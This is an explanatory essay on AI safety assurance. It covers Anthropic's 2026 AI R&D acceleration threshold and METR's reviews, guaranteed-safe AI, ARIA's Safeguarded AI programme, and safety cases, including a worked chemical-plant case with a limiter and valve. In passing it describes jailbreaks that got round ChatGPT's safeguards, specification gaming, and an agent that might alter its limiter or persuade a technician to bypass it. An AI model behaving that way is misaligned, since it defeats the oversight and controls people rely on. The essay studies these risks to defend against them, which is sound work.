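In November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met one of the thresholds in its own safety policy. The threshold is numerical, since it concerns AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve, but it is not a probability of harm. Even a limit of this kind can be hard to apply, as the months before the declaration show.

Anthropic publishes periodic reports on the risks from its models. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed the section on automated research in the February report. METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was "very low", and criticized the company's use of a staff survey.

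Anthropic's 186-page risk report for August 2026 still graded risks in words. According to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also revised its view of the risk from familiar chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that screen for dangerous requests, which meant that an earlier rating had relied on a safeguard that was not fully working. The risk from automated research stayed at "low", but the company's best tests for it had become too easy to be informative.

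Anthropic told the public in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it gave a central estimate just under two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from one of the company's indicators that the pace had risen by a factor of 1.97.

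METR then spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how analysts treat the test results, and falls to 1.4 if they include other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the extra speed to AI. Counting only AI's share gives a factor of about 1.8, so someone could argue that Anthropic had not reached the threshold.

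In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed (reported in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

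Five days later, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company had published an assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, the day before. The assessment said that the model had not met the threshold, but called this judgement uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. Acting on expected progress is sensible for a policy meant to give early warning, but it means that the decision rested on a forecast outsiders can't check.

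Readers can't check much of the evidence for METR's conclusions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR was at least allowed to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had worked under tighter terms for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it made no redactions.

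The outside review was worth having, because METR reached a less reassuring conclusion than the one Anthropic had given the public in August. But Anthropic wrote the threshold, revised it that same month, made the estimate and controlled what the reviewers could publish. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects AI companies to change or get around a threshold whenever crossing it seems harmless.

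At Darlington, the regulator's consultant could redo the proofs, and the regulator could keep the reactor shut until it was satisfied. METR cannot block a model's release. The European Commission has had some power over models since August 2026, when it gained the right to demand information and access to them and to order recalls. But under the Code of Practice, it would check a developer's estimate against a limit the developer had chosen.

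## Formal guarantees and safety cases for AI systems

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing alone cannot show a powerful AI system to be safe. As evidence, it cites ChatGPT, which OpenAI tested for months before release, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day. The paper proposes that developers supply a mathematical guarantee, and it calls a system that comes with one "guaranteed safe". Other researchers prefer safety cases, which can combine such a guarantee with weaker kinds of evidence.

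### A world model, a specification and a verifier

A guaranteed-safe system needs three components besides the AI itself:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- **A safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** shows that the system meets the specification, provided the world behaves as the model describes.

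One of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples is an AI that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The specification requires the AI to reject any sequence that could help someone make a pathogen or toxin. The world model describes how a molecule's structure relates to disease. For each order the AI accepts, the verifier must show that the risk of harmful use is below a set limit.

The world model lets the specification cover outcomes as well as outputs. Bak and Tran, for example, needed a model of how aircraft move to discover that the ACAS Xu networks could let two aircraft collide.

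People are the hardest thing to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing everything a person might do instead of predicting what they will do. For a warehouse robot, the model might include a worker walking in any direction at up to two metres per second. The verifier would then have to show that the robot avoids the worker whichever way they go. The guarantee would not hold if a worker ran, and a robot this cautious might stop too often to be useful.

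### Three forms of guarantee

The guarantee can take any of three forms:

- a formal proof that the system always meets the specification
- a sound upper bound on the probability that it does not, meaning that the true probability within the world model is never higher
- an estimate of such a bound, which converges on the right answer as the computer does more work

Suppose the verifier calculates a one-in-a-million chance that the robot will hit someone during a shift. If that figure is a sound upper bound, the true chance within the model is no higher. If it is a converging estimate, the true chance could be one in a thousand, which a longer calculation would eventually show.

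Dalrymple and colleagues also rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to check. Methods that only converge on the right answer eventually are at level 6. The minimum for a strong guarantee is level 8, where a tester who stops early knows how much remains unchecked. Their definition of guaranteed-safe AI therefore includes estimates that fall below their own minimum for a strong guarantee.

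### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a University of Montreal computer scientist and a co-author of the paper, has proposed a system called "Scientist AI" that relies on a converging estimate. It would learn many possible theories of how the world works and judge how probable each one is, given the data. It would use these theories to estimate the chance that another AI's proposed action causes harm, and would block the action if that chance was too high.

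Suppose a factory's AI wants to release a chemical into a river. Under a theory with 99% probability, the chance of harm is one in a million. Under a rival theory with 1% probability, the chemical builds up in fish and the chance of harm is one in 100. The overall estimate is

(0.99 × 10^-6) + (0.01 × 10^-2) ≈ 10^-4.

With a limit of 10^-5, the system blocks the release. But if its neural network wrongly gives the rival theory a probability of only 0.01%, the estimate falls to about 2 × 10^-6 and the system allows the release.

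A certifier could not check the network's estimate of the risk of harm the way it would check a proof. A program of a few hundred lines can confirm a proof, whoever or whatever found it. To accept the estimate, the certifier would have to trust the network or examine its record. Examining the record raises the usual difficulty of testing for rare failures, because confirming with 95% confidence that actions rated at a one-in-a-million risk are that safe would take about three million such actions without harm.

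Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that developers could keep training the network while it is in use, estimate its error by sampling, and favour theories that people can read. These measures would make mistakes easier to find, but the certifier would still need a reason to believe the error estimate. Even a perfect calculation would depend on the theories and data the system started with.

### DO-333's conditions applied to AI

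Aviation's DO-333 sets conditions that a proof must meet before it can replace tests. The table shows how they apply to a program that limits a robot arm's speed and to a general-purpose AI model.

| Condition | Speed limiter | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Exact notation | "Speed never exceeds 0.5 metres per second" | "Never give harmful advice" has no agreed mathematical definition |
| Sound method | Available | Exact methods are far too slow for networks of this size |
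| Justified assumptions | Engineers can measure the motor and sensors | Assumptions would have to cover users, other software and society |
| Conservative model | Engineers can overstate the arm's momentum | The model would need to allow for anything people might do with an answer |
| Complete requirements | An output for every input | Nobody can list the acceptable answers to every request |
| No extraneous code | Each line traces to a requirement | No single weight corresponds to a requirement |
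| Proof applies to the installed program | A verified compiler or a comparison with the binary can show this | Possible in principle, but only for properties someone has proved |

The speed limiter can meet every condition with existing methods. The general-purpose model's main difficulty is that nobody can write down what to prove. Faster proof tools would help with only one of its other problems, the lack of a practical sound method.

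Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend narrower goals that avoid much of this difficulty, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens, or AI chips that work only in a permitted location. They expect these to be useful even if their more ambitious plans fail.

### Whether the model and the specification are right

A common objection is that the real world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a system that is proved safe for n steps is actually safe with a probability of at least

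(1 − ε)^n.

This formula also shows how accurate the model has to be. With a one in a million chance of error per step, the guarantee after a million steps is only about 37%. To reach 99.99% over the same number of steps, ε would have to be about 10^-10, and confirming that by observation would take about 30 billion steps without an error.

They also argue that an AI capable of taking over would need to carry out complicated plans reliably, so if such an AI is possible, accurate world models must be possible too. This is less convincing, because a verifier has to rule out every plan that could cause harm, while an attacker needs only one that works. The AI's world model might also be in a form that no human could audit.

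Their broadest reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This helps a regulator, who can challenge a written assumption. But a test in real conditions can sometimes reveal a danger that nobody thought to model. Before the Warsaw accident, landing an A320 on a wet runway in a strong wind might have exposed the problem with reverse thrust, even if the engineers had no model of aquaplaning.

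Specifications raise a similar problem. "Harm" is vague, so engineers substitute something they can measure, and a capable AI may satisfy the substitute without achieving what they wanted. If a hospital required proof that its scheduling system never leaves a registered patient waiting more than four hours, the system could comply by delaying registration. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that most other approaches to AI safety also have to formalize what they want, and that AI could help people find flaws in a draft specification. Both points are fair, but most other approaches do not offer a guarantee.

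Their most practical answer is to have a separate program monitor for signs that the world model is wrong and hand control to a trustworthy backup, such as one that brings a driverless car to a safe stop. This works if there is a safe state to return to and enough time to reach it. It would not help once a chatbot has explained how to make a weapon.

### The ARIA programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to its Safeguarded AI programme. At the launch, ARIA compared the programme's intended guarantees to the safety standards of nuclear power and passenger aviation, according to The Next Web's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024).

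#### The original rule

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, set out the plan as the programme's first director. A developer would deploy an AI system only if

P(unsafe outcome | C) ≤ p for every starting condition C in a defined set.

Ordinary tests often average the results over a list of questions, which can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a controller for an electricity grid causes a blackout half the time in one of 1,000 weather patterns and never in the others. Its average failure rate is 0.05%, so it would meet a limit of 0.1% on the average. But it would fail Dalrymple's rule, which applies the limit to each weather pattern separately.

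One example specification requires a probability below 10^-4 that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. How strict this is depends on the period it covers. If it covered one day, a thousand such systems could together harm someone about every ten days.

Dalrymple planned to use AI to help build the world model and search for the proof. A formally verified program would then check the proof. This "gatekeeper" would let people use a powerful AI without having to trust it.

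#### The change of direction

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained AI systems to work this way, and later reported moving £18 million from it to proof and modelling tools. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that commercial models were improving faster than expected and would probably gain many of the necessary skills anyway.

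ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application. It had wanted to show that companies could offer powerful AI through a much safer interface than a general chat service. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page explains that rapid progress disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

Nora Ammann then took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. In the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann judged timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme now aims mainly to make society more resilient, for example by using AI to write software that attackers can't break into.

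The early projects on physical systems have laid useful groundwork. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. Another developed a method for coordinating large numbers of devices on an electricity grid, according to PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*. Neither result is an AI controller in service with a proved limit on harm. Ammann's plan is still to pursue certified control of physical systems as the tools mature, and the programme ends in late 2027.

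Politics and timing explain much of the change, so it does not show that Dalrymple's rule is unworkable. But a regulator that wanted to adopt the rule now would have no finished example from ARIA to follow.

### What AI does to the cost of proof

ARIA's new focus depends on proofs taking much less work. Verifying the seL4 microkernel took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for cybersecurity projects. That is about 340 lines of code per person-year. The proofs for the CompCert compiler took six person-years and were about 100,000 lines long.

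AI can take over much of this work because finding a proof is mostly a search through possible steps. In a 2025 benchmark, researchers gave general-purpose models 12,504 formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The success rate depended on the programming language:

| Language | Programs verified |
|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% |
| Rust, with the Verus proof tool | 44% |
| Lean | 27% |

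These results are for 2025 models, so the rates are probably higher now, but they measure how often the models succeeded, not how much labour they saved on a real product. In May 2026 ARIA still regarded it as a hypothesis that AI could make this kind of proof practical at scale, and offered £20 million to test it. It planned to fund three to six teams, typically of two to four people, and to give each team up to about £200,000 of computing per eight-week cycle. Teams would spend six weeks of each cycle building and proving a component.

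The schedule suggests how much labour ARIA hopes to save. If four people verified a program of seL4's size in one cycle, they would use about half a person-year, roughly a fiftieth of what seL4 took. Cheaper proofs would remove one of the main reasons so few aircraft manufacturers have used DO-333.

The AI that writes a proof does not have to be trustworthy, because the checker rejects an invalid proof whatever its source. But the checker does not catch a flawed specification. Given the incomplete rudder contract from the DO-333 example, an AI could supply the useless program that always returns zero, along with a valid proof. For this reason, Ammann expects human attention to shift to specifications and assumptions, and also wants certifiers to have evidence that a proof applies to the system in use.

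ARIA therefore plans to have an independent team spend a week of each cycle attacking the finished software. Some formally verified software has passed such a test before. In HACMS, an American military research programme, systems that included seL4 withstood sustained attacks, even on a helicopter with a crew.

With this, it takes less work to prove things about the ordinary software around a large neural network, such as a program that limits what an AI agent can do. It doesn't prove anything about how the network itself will behave.

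### Safety cases for AI

A safety case can use such a proof without depending on it for everything. Buhl and colleagues divide an AI safety case into four parts, which they illustrate with an imaginary chatbot:

- **Scope.** The case covers a particular model, available to anyone with a free account, and allows for a year of improvements in how people use it. Beyond that, the developer must write a new case.
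- **Objective.** The yearly probability that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths is below 10^-7.
- **Argument.** The model is not capable enough to cause such an event, because it stays below certain capability limits.
- **Evidence.** This includes expert advice on where to set those limits, test results, attempts by outsiders to draw out dangerous behaviour, and a forecast of future improvements.

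The objective is a probability target, but none of the evidence measures that probability. By the formula for failure-free tests, measuring it directly would take 30 million years of failure-free testing. The experts therefore use their judgement to get from "this model failed our biology test" to 10^-7. Buhl and colleagues offer the example as an illustration and do not claim it would be good enough for a real model.

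Combining the confidence in each claim is also difficult. If an argument needs ten independent claims to be true and the assessor is 95% sure of each, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. To be 99.9% sure of the conclusion, the assessor would have to be about 99.99% sure of every claim.

Safety cases suit a fast-changing technology because a regulator doesn't have to prescribe methods that may soon be out of date. Instead, the developer, who usually knows most about the system, has to explain why it is safe. But regulators have to use more judgement, and outsiders may find it hard to check their decisions if parts of the case are secret. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases prevent accidents, although most practitioners consider them effective.

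#### Fixed requirements and probabilities together

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, published in December 2025 by researchers mostly from the group SaferAI, compares nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines. All five combine deterministic requirements, which a design either passes or fails, with probability estimates.

In nuclear power, for example, a designer must show that emergency cooling would still protect the core after a major pipe break, even if the worst single failure in a safety system happened at the same time. A separate probabilistic assessment covers thousands of other possible accidents. The FAA similarly combines a ban on single failures with a 10^-9 limit.

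SaferAI's researchers conclude that AI should have both deterministic and probabilistic requirements, and that this calls for research into provably safe AI, because nobody can predict the behaviour of current models from their design. The comparison with nuclear power and aviation supports the first conclusion better than the second, because most deterministic requirements in those industries rely on physical calculations, stress tests and rules about backup equipment rather than formal proof. An AI regulator could similarly require that no single failure of a model can cause a disaster, and a developer might comply by adding a mechanical barrier.

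### A case for an AI agent in a chemical plant

Ammann describes a design for physical systems with a main controller, a monitor and a backup. A safety case could use a similar design. In an invented example, an AI agent decides when to heat a sealed vessel, which may burst if the pressure exceeds 10 bar. The owner will accept one burst in 10,000 years, or 10^-4 per year.

The agent can't turn on the heater itself. It sends requests to a limiter, a short conventional program that reads the pressure every second and keeps the heater off if the reading is above 8 bar. If the pressure still reaches 9.7 bar, a mechanical valve vents the vessel.

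#### The proof

Engineers establish three facts about the plant. The heater raises the pressure by at most 0.2 bar per second. The pressure can keep rising at that rate for up to five seconds after the heater goes off. The sensor is wrong by at most 0.3 bar.

In the worst case, the sensor shows 8 bar when the pressure is really 8.3. The limiter allows one more second of heating, and the pressure then rises for another five seconds:

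8.3 + 0.2 + (5 × 0.2) = 9.5 bar.

The pressure therefore stays below 10 bar whatever the agent requests. The proof does not depend on how the agent works, so it would still hold if the owner replaced the agent with a different model.

#### The hardware and the tests

Suppose the limiter's sensor, computer and relay together fail dangerously once in a million hours, and technicians test them once a year. The formula used for shutdown valves under IEC 61508 then implies that the limiter is unavailable 0.44% of the time on average. The mechanical valve fails to open one time in 200.

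The developer also tests the agent in 3,000 simulated eight-hour shifts, and it never makes a request that would burst an unprotected vessel. This gives 95% confidence that it makes such a request in fewer than one shift in 1,000. A plant that runs day and night has 1,095 shifts a year, so it would see at most about 1.1 dangerous requests. The estimated frequency of a burst is

1.1 × 0.0044 × 0.005 ≈ 2.4 × 10^-5 per year,

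about a quarter of what the owner will accept.

Now suppose the tests were misleading and the agent makes a dangerous request on every shift. Whenever the limiter fails, the mechanical valve soon has to act, and the staff then repair the limiter. The limiter fails about 0.0088 times a year, so the frequency becomes

0.0088 × 0.005 ≈ 4.4 × 10^-5 per year.

This is still less than half the owner's limit, so the case barely depends on the agent's good behaviour.

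#### The remaining assumptions

The case still depends on several things that neither the proof nor the calculation establishes:

- **Chemistry.** If someone puts a more reactive mixture in the vessel, the pressure could rise faster than 0.2 bar per second.
- **Access.** The agent must have no way to change the limiter's program or persuade a technician to bypass it.
- **Independence.** The limiter and the valve must not fail from a shared cause, such as a maintenance mistake.
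- **Other hazards.** The agent might cause a toxic leak without ever raising the pressure.

If a shared cause also disabled the valve in just 1% of limiter failures, the badly behaved agent would cause about 1.3 × 10^-4 bursts a year, which is above the limit. If the agent's test results were right, the rate would be about 7 × 10^-5, which is acceptable. The safety case would then depend on the test evidence, so the owner would have to repeat the tests before installing a new model.

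The same approach could work wherever a general-purpose model acts through a narrow channel. For example, a company could prove that an AI agent can't spend more than £1,000 a day. But the proof would not show that the agent's purchases are harmless, and the spending limit would not restrict what the agent tells people. A chatbot's answers have no equivalent of a pressure reading that a simple program could check.

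### Nimrod and confirmation bias

A safety case can look complete but miss a critical hazard. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot pipe.

BAE Systems finished a safety case for the Nimrod the year before the accident. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that it was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. The people involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for some 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. He concluded that a careful safety case would have been the best chance to prevent the accident.

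Nancy Leveson, who had earlier advised on the Darlington software, argues that safety cases encourage this kind of mistake. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice supporting evidence and overlook the rest. SaferAI's researchers report that Leveson thinks the exercise would work better if people tried to show that the system is unsafe.

AI companies face the same temptation, especially if they write the safety case when a model is finished and a launch date is near. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticize AI safety cases for concentrating on the decision to deploy. In established safety engineering, work on the case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. An aircraft engine is safe because of choices its engineers made throughout development, and tests such as firing birds into it are only part of the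 argument. An early safety case for an AI model might lead the developer to change the training data so that the model never learns how to make a weapon.

Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that merely approves decisions already made. They still support safety cases for AI, provided developers use them from the start to find and reduce hazards. Buhl and colleagues try to counter the bias by having the reviewer presume that the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. This helps only to the extent that the reviewer is independent. The Nimrod safety case had an outside adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, which Haddon-Cave criticized for failing to do its job properly.
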